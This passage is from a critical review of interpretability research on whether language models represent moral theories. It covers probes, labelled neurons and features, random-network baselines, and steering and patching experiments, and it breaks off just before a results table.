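Xu and colleagues also examined whether a model becomes inconsistent when its deontology and utilitarianism probes disagree. They defined a conflict score,

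C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u),

where p_d and p_u are the probabilities that the deontology and utilitarianism probes give to the label 1. Each confidence, c = 2|p − 0.5|, runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for certainty. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and the conflict score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the second probability is 0.45 instead, the score falls to 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, because one probe is nearly undecided.

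They took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores, had the model answer each one ten times, and measured how evenly its answers divided between A and B. Conflict was correlated with inconsistency in all three models they report:

| Model | Scenarios | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
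| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

These correlations account for 8% to 13% of the variation in consistency. Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios also tends to make a correlation stronger than it would be across all of them.

The utilitarianism probe was trained only to tell which of two scenarios is more pleasant. A prompt about someone's excuse for not walking the dog has no second scenario to compare, so the probe's output has no obvious meaning. Disagreement between the probes therefore doesn't necessarily show that the theories disagree, or that duty and welfare conflict inside the model.

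### What the later checks changed

After submitting their paper, Xu and colleagues reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning. The probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions were only weakly correlated, so the probes had partly learned the phrasing of the ETHICS templates. The paper reports these results in its limitations section.

Xu and colleagues also steered the models along the probes' directions. This changed how much a model preferred option A or B but did not make its ethical judgments more accurate. The labels could explain this. In the utilitarianism category, the label was 1 when scenario A was more pleasant. They randomised the order of the scenarios, so a probe could not succeed by always favouring A, but the label still identified the correct letter. The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model's answer.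 A direction that represented "about to answer A" would predict the label well whenever the model would answer correctly, and pushing the activations along it would make the model answer A more often, whether or not A was correct.

The third problem is that Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty. A confusing scenario could make two probes disagree and also make the model's answers vary, without either causing the other. To rule this out, researchers could check whether the conflict score still predicts inconsistency after they account for how strongly the model favours one answer. That margin is the obvious baseline because it is easy to measure and involves no moral theory.

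Xu and colleagues maintain that the uneven transfer, the rise in accuracy over the layers, and the overlap between categories still hold as descriptive findings. These findings do describe how these probes perform on these prompts, but the interpretation of the uneven transfer is weaker than Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that probes relying on surface cues would transfer uniformly. But each category has its own question and its own style of scenario, so a probe that had learned the phrasing of one category should fail on another, and do better where the phrasing is similar. Separate templates therefore explain the transfer results at least as well as separate representations of moral theories do.

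### Probes on written reasoning

Huang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by probing models as the models wrote out their moral reasoning. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B at the last token of each reasoning step. Their scoring model had divided points among the five moral theories at each step, and they trained linear probes to predict the whole division, not just the leading theory. For each model, they used 350 scenarios for training and 75 for the final test.

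The error measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted division matches the real one. The main baseline predicted the average division for that step, regardless of the scenario.

| Model | Best layer | Error of probe | Error of step average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63 of 81 | 0.123 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17 of 81 | 0.137 | 0.165 |

The probes reduced the error by 22% for Llama and 17% for Qwen, so the activations contain information about which theories a step will be scored as using. In Llama, 26 layers performed almost as well as the best one, so the exact layer matters less than it might seem.

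The labels describe the text of each step, and the activations come from a model that has just written that text. If the model has written two sentences about rights and duties, its activations will contain some trace of them, whatever led the model to write them. Huang and colleagues did not report how well a classifier could predict the labels from the words alone. Without that comparison, the results do not show that the activations reveal anything about the model's reasoning that a reader could not learn from the text.

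The scenario's category may also have helped the probe. The ETHICS scenarios were split equally among four categories, and the leading theory at the models' final step often matched the category. For Llama, that theory was virtue ethics for 67% of the virtue items and utilitarianism for 52% of the utilitarianism items. A probe could therefore beat the step average by recognising the category. An average for each combination of step and category would be a harder baseline.

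Huang and colleagues also trained a probe on one model and tested it on the other. The error was 0.182 in both directions, worse than the step average. They take this as evidence that model-specific components dominate the representation of moral theories. But a given position in the list of activations need not mean the same thing in two networks that different companies trained separately. Even if both models represented the theories in the same way, we would expect the transfer to fail unless someone first mapped one set of activations onto the other.

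### Six moral foundations in separate directions

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) reports that models keep six moral "frameworks" in distinct directions. These frameworks are the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The paper notes in a footnote that "framework" does not refer to positions such as deontology or utilitarianism. Even if the result is correct, it gives no direct evidence that a model distinguishes those moral theories.

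The study covers three models from the OLMo family. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to separate 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. All six probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer, though on only 16 test sentences. In the smaller OLMo-2 model, accuracy was at least 94% at the first layer the study examined. The model can do little to combine words into a judgment by such an early layer, so vocabulary may be enough to separate the sentences.

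Reblitz-Richardson then compared the probes' directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was about 0.26, so the probes had not all found the same general moral signal, but their directions partly overlapped. The six directions also spanned five dimensions, the maximum for six directions once their average has been subtracted. This is not strong evidence of independence because, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, six random directions would also span about five.

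To find out whether the common component was specifically moral, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average similarity was only 0.013, so probes trained this way don't always share a direction. However, care and fairness, as moral concerns, are more closely related than tense and topic. The moral probes might share a direction just because their subjects are related, as probes for six kinds of weather might. Reblitz-Richardson also leaves open whether the common component is emotional, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged. The paper notes that testing this would require matched sentences that differ in emotion but not in morality.

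For every foundation, the direction derived from an independent set of 30 moral vignettes had a weak positive similarity to the original, between 0.07 and 0.21. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations for moral sentences without using the labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. A probe can find the six directions, but they are not the main way in which the activations differ.

The boldest claim, from Reblitz-Richardson's abstract, is that the model represents moral tension itself, not a resolved judgment. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to separate dilemmas, sentences in which two moral foundations conflict, from neutral sentences. The directions of the two foundations involved accounted for about 12% of each dilemma direction, compared with 4% for unrelated pairs of foundations. But nobody asked the models for a judgment, and the probes only had to tell dilemmas from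 neutral sentences. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the other 88% of each direction to the conflict in some places and probably to writing style in another. Either explanation is possible, but the probes found something about moral conflict only if the first is right.

When Reblitz-Richardson applied the original probes to the dilemmas, those for authority and loyalty performed close to chance, but their directions still ranked the moral sentence above its neutral partner in more than 90% of pairs. The change in style had shifted all the scores, so the old threshold no longer separated the two groups. The 51% transfer from commonsense morality to justice in the earlier study by Xu and colleagues might have a similar cause. They could check by testing whether the commonsense probe ranks just scenarios above unjust ones, regardless of threshold.

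The near-perfect accuracies also depend on the task, because telling moral text from neutral text is much easier than recovering the finer distinctions that people make. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tested linear probes on the harder task of reconstructing a profile of ten numbers that describe how people categorised a text morally. The best model's probe accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the profiles (R² = 0.26).

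### Rivals that a framework probe has to beat

A probe for a moral theory could be accurate because it has detected something else that goes with the labels. Four rivals are especially likely:

| Rival | What the probe may have detected | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Template wording | Phrases typical of one category | Use the same templates for every theory, and test on paraphrases |
| Option position | The letter the model is about to give | Swap the letters, or ask for an answer without options |
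| Difficulty | How uncertain the model is | Compare cases on which the model favours its answer equally strongly |
| General acceptability | Whether the act seems all right | Test on cases where the theories disagree |

Wording is also a problem outside the ETHICS templates. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) searched 14 models for moral features, and the features it found tracked the cue word in the prompt.

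General acceptability is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because deontology and utilitarianism agree about most acts. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 test cases, and researchers train a probe to predict the deontological verdict. A probe that had learned the utilitarian verdict instead would still be right on those 90 cases and wrong only on the ten where the theories disagree. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy on the cases of disagreement separately. They can't do this with ETHICS, which labels each item under only one category.

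Kahane and colleagues' brain-imaging experiment suggests a better design, because it separated whether an answer was utilitarian from whether it was counterintuitive. On their dilemmas, a probe that tracked only what most people find acceptable would match the deontological answer about killing one person to save several, but the utilitarian answer about lying to prevent serious harm. A probe for the deontological verdict would have to match the deontological answer in both cases.

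If a probe passed this test on new templates, with the letters swapped and difficulty matched, that would be good evidence that the model's activations carry the verdict that deontology gives. The model might still reach its own verdict in some other way.

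## Evidence from labelled neurons and features

To train a probe, researchers choose the labels first and then look for a direction that predicts them. With labelled neurons and features, they start with the unit, and a person or a language model then labels it. Neuroscientists assign functions to brain regions in much the same way, by listing the tasks during which a region was active. Inferring from an active "ethical duties" unit that a model applied a duty is therefore the closest parallel to the reverse inferences that Poldrack criticised.

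### How a unit gets its description

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, took their labels from Transluce, a platform that automatically describes a model's neurons. Its software collects the texts on which a neuron is most active, and a language model trained for this task proposes several descriptions of what activates the neuron. A second model uses each description to predict how active the neuron will be on various texts, and the software keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

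Another way to score a label is a sorting task. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model described each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used only the description to sort 20 new texts into those that activated the neuron and those that didn't. There were ten of each, so guessing would score 0.5. The descriptions averaged 0.866 for neurons in a network built to keep only a few neurons active at once, and 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

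A description may score highly only because the comparison is easy, as with the invented "consequences" feature. If the non-activating texts have nothing to do with duty, the descriptions "moral duties", "words about obligation" and "philosophy exercises" could all distinguish them from the activating texts equally well. Testing a rental agreement, which is full of obligations but contains no philosophy, would help to tell these descriptions apart.

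Labels also tend to fit a unit's strongest responses better than its weaker ones. Suppose a unit's activity runs from 0 to 10. It exceeds 8 on 100 texts in a large collection, and 95 of those are about moral duty. It lies between 2 and 4 on another 10,000 texts, of which 500 are about moral duty and most of the rest are instructions containing the word "must". Someone who reads the top 100 texts will label the unit "moral duty". That label is right for 95% of the texts above 8 but only 5% of those between 2 and 4, so if all we know about a text is that the unit's activity was 3, the text is probably not about moral duty.

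*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores fell significantly when the researchers tested labels only on randomly chosen text, without the fragments that had activated each feature most. The features still scored better than the alternatives in the study. The labels were therefore informative across the range of activations, but less so than the top examples suggested.

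Some units have no single correct description, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Transluce also groups neurons with similar descriptions, and a sports group was among the ten largest for eight of 17 prompts about dilemmas, policies and ethics, including questions about abortion, immigration and gun control. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a neuron labelled "competitive sports" may also respond to strategic competition, which could explain its activity on the Prisoner's Dilemma but is unlikely to explain its activity on abortion. We discount the sports label because it is implausible, but we would readily believe an ethics label on the same prompt, even though the same procedure produced both.

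### Ethics-labelled neurons in 54 moral prompts

Dasdan and colleagues asked how prominent ethical neurons are when a model considers a moral question. They gave Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model, 54 prompts in four sets. For each prompt, they recorded the neurons whose activity exceeded its usual range, typically 21,000 to 50,000 of them, and ranked them by how far they exceeded it. They counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "duty", "harm" or "fairness". They excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used such a word in a non-ethical sense.

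| Prompts | Number | Ethics-labelled share | Median position of first ethics-labelled neuron | Share among top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, policy and questions about ethics | 17 | 5.1% | 9 | 10% |
| Role-play scenarios | 6 | 5.7% | 9 | 10% |
| Trolley problem, varying the mechanism | 15 | 5.3% | 3 | 21% |
| Trolley problem, varying the people | 16 | 5.3% | 3 | 20% |

The overall share hardly depends on how closely a prompt concerns ethics. In the first set, a question about taxing the wealthy had a share of about 5.5%, while a question about how the model was trained to process ethics and morality had the lowest share, 4.2%. Dasdan and colleagues did not collect matched non-moral prompts, so we can't tell whether 5% is high or low. If a request for a recipe also produced 5%, the figure would reflect how often Transluce's descriptions contain words from the list, rather than anything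 particular to moral questions.

The word list has gaps that matter for moral theories. As printed, it matches "duty" and "consequence" but not their plurals. A neuron described as responding to "the consequences of an action" would not count as ethical unless its description contained another listed word.

The ranking is more interesting than the share, since ethics-labelled neurons are about four times as common among the top ten neurons on trolley prompts as they are overall. But much of this difference depends on whether neuron 3837 in layer 16 is labelled correctly. Its description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people, and it was among the top ten on every trolley prompt. When Dasdan and colleagues recounted it as non-ethical, the median position of the first ethics-labelled neuron moved from 3 to 6 in one of the two main trolley sets and to 7 in the other, and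 the fourfold difference shrank to about twofold.

This neuron also shows how little a label may reveal about a verdict. A researcher who found it strongly active might conclude that the model was reasoning as a utilitarian. Yet of the model's 31 responses in the two main trolley sets, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended doing nothing and 11 made no definite recommendation. The neuron ranked in the top ten on all 31 prompts, so its high rank could not have told us which answers would be utilitarian. (The neuron rankings and the responses came from separate runs of the same prompts, so we cannot match them one to one.)

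We also can't tell when the neuron was active, because Transluce's display takes each neuron's highest score from the whole conversation, including the model's answer. A neuron that responds to the word "utilitarian" would rank high if the model wrote a paragraph on utilitarianism after reaching a verdict. Dasdan and colleagues point out that a better test would measure activity before and during the answer separately.

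One broader hypothesis, which gives the paper its title, is that the wording of the prompt determines which neurons rank highest, and the model then forms its answer within that frame. Neurons with descriptions such as "override" and "junction" rose to the top of the ranking when the trolley problem involved software or a laser sensor. Changing the mechanism also rearranged the top eight neurons more than changing the people did. The variant with top neurons most like those in the original lever case put the user's sibling on the side track, a change many people would consider morally important. However, Dasdan and colleagues acknowledge that the same pattern would appear if neurons only responded to words in the prompt and had no influence on the answer.

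They also conjecture that ethics-labelled neurons appear near the top of the list when identifiable people face concrete harm, whether or not the prompt uses moral vocabulary. The first such neuron was at position 78 for a request to rank moral foundations and at position 3 for the footbridge case. But it was at position 2 for a question about the role of the United States in world affairs, and at position 37 for a scenario about implanting false memories in a dying child. The conjecture needs to be tested on new prompts, because almost any explanation could be adjusted to fit these results.

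### Why a small share does not mean a small role

A competent judgment about a medical dilemma requires information about illness, treatment and the law, and neurons that carry this information will have medical and legal labels. Dasdan and colleagues are therefore right to reject the 5% as a measure of how much ethics contributes to the model's answers.

The problem is especially clear for utilitarian reasoning. Suppose a model decides the switch case by comparing five deaths with one. The units that most affect its choice might represent the number of people on each track and which number is larger. They would probably be labelled "quantities" and "comparisons", so the word list would miss them. Units that help the model write "from a utilitarian perspective" would count as ethical even if they had no effect on the choice.

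A count also gives every neuron equal weight. Among 30,000 active neurons, a single one might determine whether the model answers "push", while 1,500 ethics-labelled ones affect only its choice of words. The reverse is equally possible. High activity doesn't show that a neuron affects the answer, since it can be far outside its usual range and still have little influence on later layers.

### Features for care and authority

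Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, selected features without relying on labels. They studied the same moral foundations as Reblitz-Richardson, except for liberty. For each one they assembled about 200 one-sentence scenarios, partly written by a language model and reviewed by people. As a control they used about 200 scenarios in which someone breaks a social convention but does nothing immoral. They then computed a direction for each foundation, for example

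care direction = average activation on care scenarios − average activation on convention scenarios.

The researchers took every fourth layer of four models with publicly available sparse autoencoders and kept the ten features whose directions were most similar to each foundation's direction.

The control is clearly better than the prompts used in the neuron study. The convention scenarios have the same format as the moral ones and are only slightly shorter, and the moral scenarios are not uniformly more negative in tone. A direction that represented only odd behaviour should largely cancel out in the subtraction.

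The directions were only modestly selective on ordinary text. Yu and colleagues tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Even at the best layer for each foundation, the base model with the clearest separation had an average gap of 0.59 standard deviations between moral posts and comparison posts. If the scores follow a bell curve and we place a threshold halfway between the two groups' averages, about 62% of moral posts and 38% of comparison posts will exceed it. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, below the 2.3 that Poldrack found for Broca's area.

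Yu and colleagues also compared the features' similarity to the foundation directions with the similarity expected for an arbitrary direction. In the Llama models, the selected features' similarity was well above this baseline at every layer they examined. This comparison must account for the selection of the ten best features. Llama's autoencoders have about 131,000 features in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If these pointed in random directions, their average similarity to any given direction would be zero, but the ten most similar would average about 0.06.

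To label the features, Yu and colleagues searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each one most. They instructed GPT-5.1 to describe the pattern neutrally and to assign a moral foundation only if the evidence was strong. Five people familiar with the theory then checked the features that had been assigned a foundation and corrected about 8% of the labels. But they checked the labels against the same strongly activating passages, so they could not tell whether a label also fit passages that activated the feature more weakly.

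Many of the surviving labels describe topics. One care feature in Llama responds to graphic accounts of suffering, which fits the foundation well. But the authority features include one for organisational management and one for mentions of assistants, whose examples include "assistant professor". In Qwen2.5-7B, a feature for descriptions of low-calorie, nutritious food counts as a care feature. A model could use these features to identify a text's topic without classifying anything in it as right or wrong.

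Yu and colleagues therefore treat steering as their main evidence that the features are morally relevant. They added a foundation's direction to the activations just before the model rated items on a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating for that foundation rose roughly linearly as they added more of the direction and fell as they subtracted it. In 17 of 20 cases, adding the ten selected features together had a stronger effect than adding the whole direction. Within the range they used, steering with the whole direction lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

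The count of 68 is somewhat inflated because Yu and colleagues searched all the layers and reported the one with the strongest suitable response. Steering might also make a model give higher ratings in general, which would raise its scores on all the foundations, including the intended one. A second questionnaire, about personal values, guards against this because its scoring subtracts the model's average rating. On that questionnaire, steering from authority towards care moved the values in the predicted direction in 76% of 84 comparisons. Guessing would give 50%, though some of the comparisons overlap. Several models shifted as predicted on every value, but one did not shift as predicted on any.

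No feature received a confident loyalty label in any of the four models, yet steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the ten features selected for loyalty changed its loyalty ratings. Yu and colleagues attribute the lack of labels to the limited number of documents they searched. A researcher who looked for loyalty features by reading labels would have missed these ten.

Even if every care feature is labelled correctly, its activation does not favour one moral theory over another. In the footbridge case, care for the five people on the track is a reason to push the man off the bridge, and care for the man is a reason not to. Utilitarians count suffering and many deontologists recognise a duty not to cause it, so we would expect a care feature to be active in both kinds of reasoning.

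The authority foundation concerns respect for leaders and traditions, which is different from deontology even though both may involve obeying rules. Kant did not think lying was wrong because an authority had forbidden it, and a consequentialist can also favour obedience because disorder harms people. Deontology and consequentialism are accounts of how concerns such as care and authority make an act right or wrong. To connect the features to a moral theory, researchers would have to find out how the model combines them, for example whether five people's injuries count for more than one person's.

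### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity apparently predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, a search through 131,000 features, with a threshold that lets through one false positive per thousand tests, would find about 131 features that only appear to respond to duty.

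Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that correcting for the number of tests would not solve a deeper problem with interpretability. They replaced the weights of BERT, an early language model, with random numbers and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several of the main patterns in its activations were correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

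A random network has learned nothing about films, but it still converts each word into numbers in a consistent way. Sentences containing "dreadful" therefore share a pattern in the network's activations, and a probe can learn to use it. Control tasks measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, while testing a probe on a random network keeps the real labels and removes everything the network learned in training.

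Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and record how well the resulting explanation scores. They then repeat the procedure on many randomised versions of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to reach the usual 5% threshold.

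When Méloux and colleagues applied the test to sentiment in BERT, probes on every layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In another model, Pythia-160m, the final layers passed at predicting where places are on a map. The test can therefore rule out doubtful findings without ruling out every finding. BERT may still represent sentiment, because its advantage over the random versions grew in later layers and a larger sample might have made it significant.

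The same difficulty applies to sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, automatic labels received similar scores for describing features from the trained and random networks. The autoencoders also reconstructed both networks' activations about equally well.

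A feature that is active only on the word "duty" would have a simple description and an excellent labelling score, yet it could exist in a network that computes nothing useful. A high score shows that someone can predict when the feature is active, but not that training produced the feature or that the model uses it. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include randomised networks for comparison and also measure how abstract a feature is, since the usual scores don't distinguish features that track a concept from features that track a word.

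As Méloux and colleagues say, beating a random network is a very low bar. A trained model may well have features for moral vocabulary, essay questions and famous thought experiments that no random network would have. If a feature passes the test, training helped produce it, but it could still be a feature for any of these things. To show that a feature tracks duties, researchers need to compare it with the specific alternative they are worried about.

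We can compare the results for the trolley neurons with chance. If we shuffled the labels so that a random 5.3% of neurons counted as ethical, the first ethical neuron would appear by position 13 half of the time. The median of 9 for the role-play scenarios and the mixed set is not far from that, while the median of 3 for the trolley prompts is much earlier than we would expect by chance. But the trolley prompts are nearly identical to one another and share a prominent neuron, so they provide far less evidence than 31 independent results would.

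Non-moral prompts would be even more informative. A researcher could keep the trolley, the lever and the numbers, but put five crates of oranges on one track and one on the other. If neuron 3837 were still among the top ten, "ethical dilemmas" and "saving people" would be wrong descriptions of what activates it. If it dropped far down the list, the researcher could put people back on the tracks and ask only how fast the trolley is going, to test whether the neuron responds to people in danger or to a choice about whom to save.

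## Evidence from steering, patching and ablation

Better prompts would help show what activates neuron 3837, but not whether the model's verdict depends on it. To test that, researchers have to change the neuron's activity and see whether the verdict changes. In Hu and colleagues' terms, such an experiment can establish the neuron's causal relevance but not its causal role. The intervention may have changed more than researchers intended, and the rest of the network may have reacted to it.

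### Compensation after ablation

Each attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. When researchers ablate a head, later parts of the network can make up for some of the loss. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda in which the amount of this self-repair varied between inputs.

Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to a model's score for "don't push", and a later head adds 2 extra points whenever the first is inactive. Ablating the first head lowers the score by only 1 point, a third of its normal contribution. On another dilemma, where the later head does not compensate, the same ablation would lower the score by 3.

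Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that shows how to detect a backup of this kind. Each half of a mouse's brain has a region that prepares the animal's next movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern. But when they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the time the mouse had to move, which showed that each side could maintain the plan and restore the other.

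Ablation can miss a process that contributes to a moral verdict if another process can produce the same verdict. Suppose a model refuses to push the man in the footbridge dilemma both because it applies a rule against killing and because it estimates that pushing would turn out badly, and either process is enough to produce the refusal. Ablating only one would leave the refusal in place, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the process, just as an inactive Broca's area is weak evidence that a person isn't processing language.

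### Framing that one model used and another ignored

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz used both probes and interventions in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), and the two kinds of evidence led to different conclusions. They compared two versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model. The pretrained version was trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow requests. Their 100 dilemmas came from the fictional worlds of *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract descriptions of each event and asked the model whether the actions were justified. They measured its answer as the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No".

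| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for sympathetic or condemning framing | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average rise in the score from condemning to sympathetic framing | 0.04 | 12.18 |

The scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. A rise of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by about 195,000. The tuned model strongly favoured "No" after the condemning version and gave the two answers nearly equal odds after the sympathetic one. In the pretrained model, the framing was nearly as easy to decode but had no detectable effect on the answer.

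Konrad and colleagues then copied the tuned model's activations at the last token of the prompt from one framing to the other, at layer 20 of 34. They did this for the 83 dilemmas in which the framing made a difference of at least 2 logits. Copying activations from the condemning version into the sympathetic one moved the sympathetic score 89% of the way to the condemning score. Copying in the other direction moved the condemning score only 52% of the way to the sympathetic score, perhaps because the model tended to condemn in any case.

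They also ablated attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average over all the prompts. Replacing the ten heads that contributed most to the framing effect cut it from 12.18 to 5.04, while replacing ten random heads made almost no difference. Another ten heads worked against the effect, and replacing them raised it to 14.65. Replacing both groups gave an effect of 7.51, which equals the original effect plus the two separate changes, so the groups showed no sign of compensating for each other.

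Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changed how the model uses an existing representation. The interventions support the part about the tuned model, but the contrast with the pretrained model is less certain. A model that has never learned to answer questions may give "Yes" and "No" scores that hardly change with any detail of a dilemma. To rule this out, researchers could check whether the pretrained model's scores change with some other fact, such as whether anyone was hurt.

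A difference in the size of an effect also doesn't necessarily mean that tuning created a new route through the network. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* compares seven models before and after instruction tuning. On moral prompts, the total effect of the attention heads changed by between −48% and +20%, but the heads' shares of it changed little.

None of this concerns moral theories. Framing also determines which facts the reader learns, and a consequentialist and a deontologist could both find some of those facts relevant to their verdict. For example, in the sympathetic version of one mass killing, the killer explains that his people will otherwise be exterminated. In the condemning version, the narrator is a refugee boy in the path of the attack.

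*Shingeki no Features*, a related study of the same model, used steering instead of patching. Adding the average difference in activations between the framings recovered less than 5% of the gap in judgment. Patching may have worked so much better because it copied the model's whole state at that token, including details of the particular dilemma and perhaps a partly formed verdict. Copying the whole state also makes it harder to tell which information mattered.

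### Early attempts to steer moral reasoning

A steering vector is more specific than a patch, since researchers choose what it should represent. *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) steered Gemma-2B using two prompts, one stating that only moral duties matter and the other that only consequences do. The method moved the model's activations towards those for one prompt and away from those for the other. Two other language models then assigned each answer to one of eight ethical schools, and the steered answers shifted towards the intended school.

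In Tlaie's main example, the model had to decide whether someone should report a parent who had committed a crime. It recommended reporting the parent whether Tlaie steered it towards duty, towards consequences or not at all, and only the reasons it gave changed. The steering may have changed how the model reached its verdict without changing the verdict, as when a Kantian and a utilitarian agree. Or it may have changed only how the model justified a verdict it would have given anyway.

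Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, steered the verdict itself by changing a few neurons in late layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at the last token of the prompt, to make the model judge acts more or less permissible. Reversing the sign of the change reversed the shift. The model's answers to neutral prompts stayed exactly the same, so the intervention is unlikely to have simply disrupted the model. But both theories have views on what is permissible, so making a model more permissive does not distinguish between them.

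Yu and colleagues steered with directions for moral foundations, and *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used directions for rules as opposed to consequences. The same method can also have different effects in different models. Huang and colleagues steered two large models while the models wrote out moral reasoning. In Qwen2.5-72B, steering strengthened the link between keeping to one moral theory and answering correctly, but in Llama-3.3-70B the link disappeared.

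Researchers usually compare a steered model with an unsteered one or with one steered with a random vector. A "deontology" vector appears to work if it makes answers more deontological than those of either comparison model. The vector might also make answers more utilitarian, for instance by making the model discuss ethics at greater length. Tlaie's classifiers could not have detected this, because they had to give each answer a single label.

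### Testing a vector against its rival

Xu and Sun devised the competing-target test for this problem. They build a vector for Kantian deontology and another for act utilitarianism in the same way, and score every answer for both theories. If the Kantian vector controls Kantian reasoning, it should raise the Kantian score more than the utilitarian vector does.

To build the vectors, Xu and Sun took 64 moral situations from two published datasets. They put each one to the model with a neutral instruction, which asked for a decision and the reasons for it, and again with an instruction to apply a theory, including its definition. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of 32. In the simplest version, a theory's vector is the average difference:

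Kantian vector = average of (activations with Kantian instruction − activations with neutral instruction).

Two other methods, both more elaborate, gave nearly the same directions. Xu and Sun then gave Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B new situations with only the neutral instruction, and added a multiple of one vector at layer 20 throughout the answer.

Another language model scored each answer for both theories. For each theory, it gave up to 2 points apiece for stating the theory's standard, applying it to the situation and using it to support the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1. An answer earns no credit just for naming a theory or reaching the verdict that the theory favours.

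Let Y_K(v) and Y_U(v) be the Kantian and utilitarian scores with vector v, and let v = 0 mean no steering. The selectivity of the Kantian vector is how much more it raises the Kantian score than the utilitarian one:

Sel(v_K) = [Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(0)] − [Y_U(v_K) − Y_U(0)].

In this formula, selectivity describes the effect of an intervention, whereas for Poldrack it described how closely a signal accompanies a process. Specificity compares the two vectors on the same score:

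Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U).

The formulas for utilitarianism swap K and U. The average of the two specificities always equals the average of the two selectivities, because the scores without steering cancel. Some invented numbers show how the test works:

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.59 | 0.60 |

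Each vector raises its own theory's score by 0.10, but almost all of that increase comes from an effect the two vectors share. The Kantian vector's selectivity is only 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, and the utilitarian vector's is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. The specificities are 0.01 and 0.02, so the average is 0.015 for both measures.

A random vector would not have revealed this, because it isn't derived from an instruction to apply a theory. The rival vector comes from such an instruction, so comparing the original vector with it removes the effect of whatever the two instructions have in common, provided that this shared part affects the answers equally under both vectors. If one vector is somewhat stronger than the other, averaging over the two theories removes most of the resulting error.

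A study that finds no significant difference may just have too little data, so Xu and Sun used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to be useful. They set the smallest useful difference at 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on the six-point scale. The two vectors fail to separate the theories if the upper 95% confidence limit for their average specificity is below 1/12. Xu and Sun also required a second statistical test to confirm the result.

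### Prompting separated the theories, but steering did not

As a check on the scoring, Xu and Sun also asked the models directly to apply one theory. This raised that theory's score and lowered the other's in all three models. The vectors had no such effect. The main experiment used eight new situations, and every combination of recipe and positive dose fell below the margin. Xu and Sun then repeated the simplest recipe at the highest dose on 24 more, with these results for all 32:

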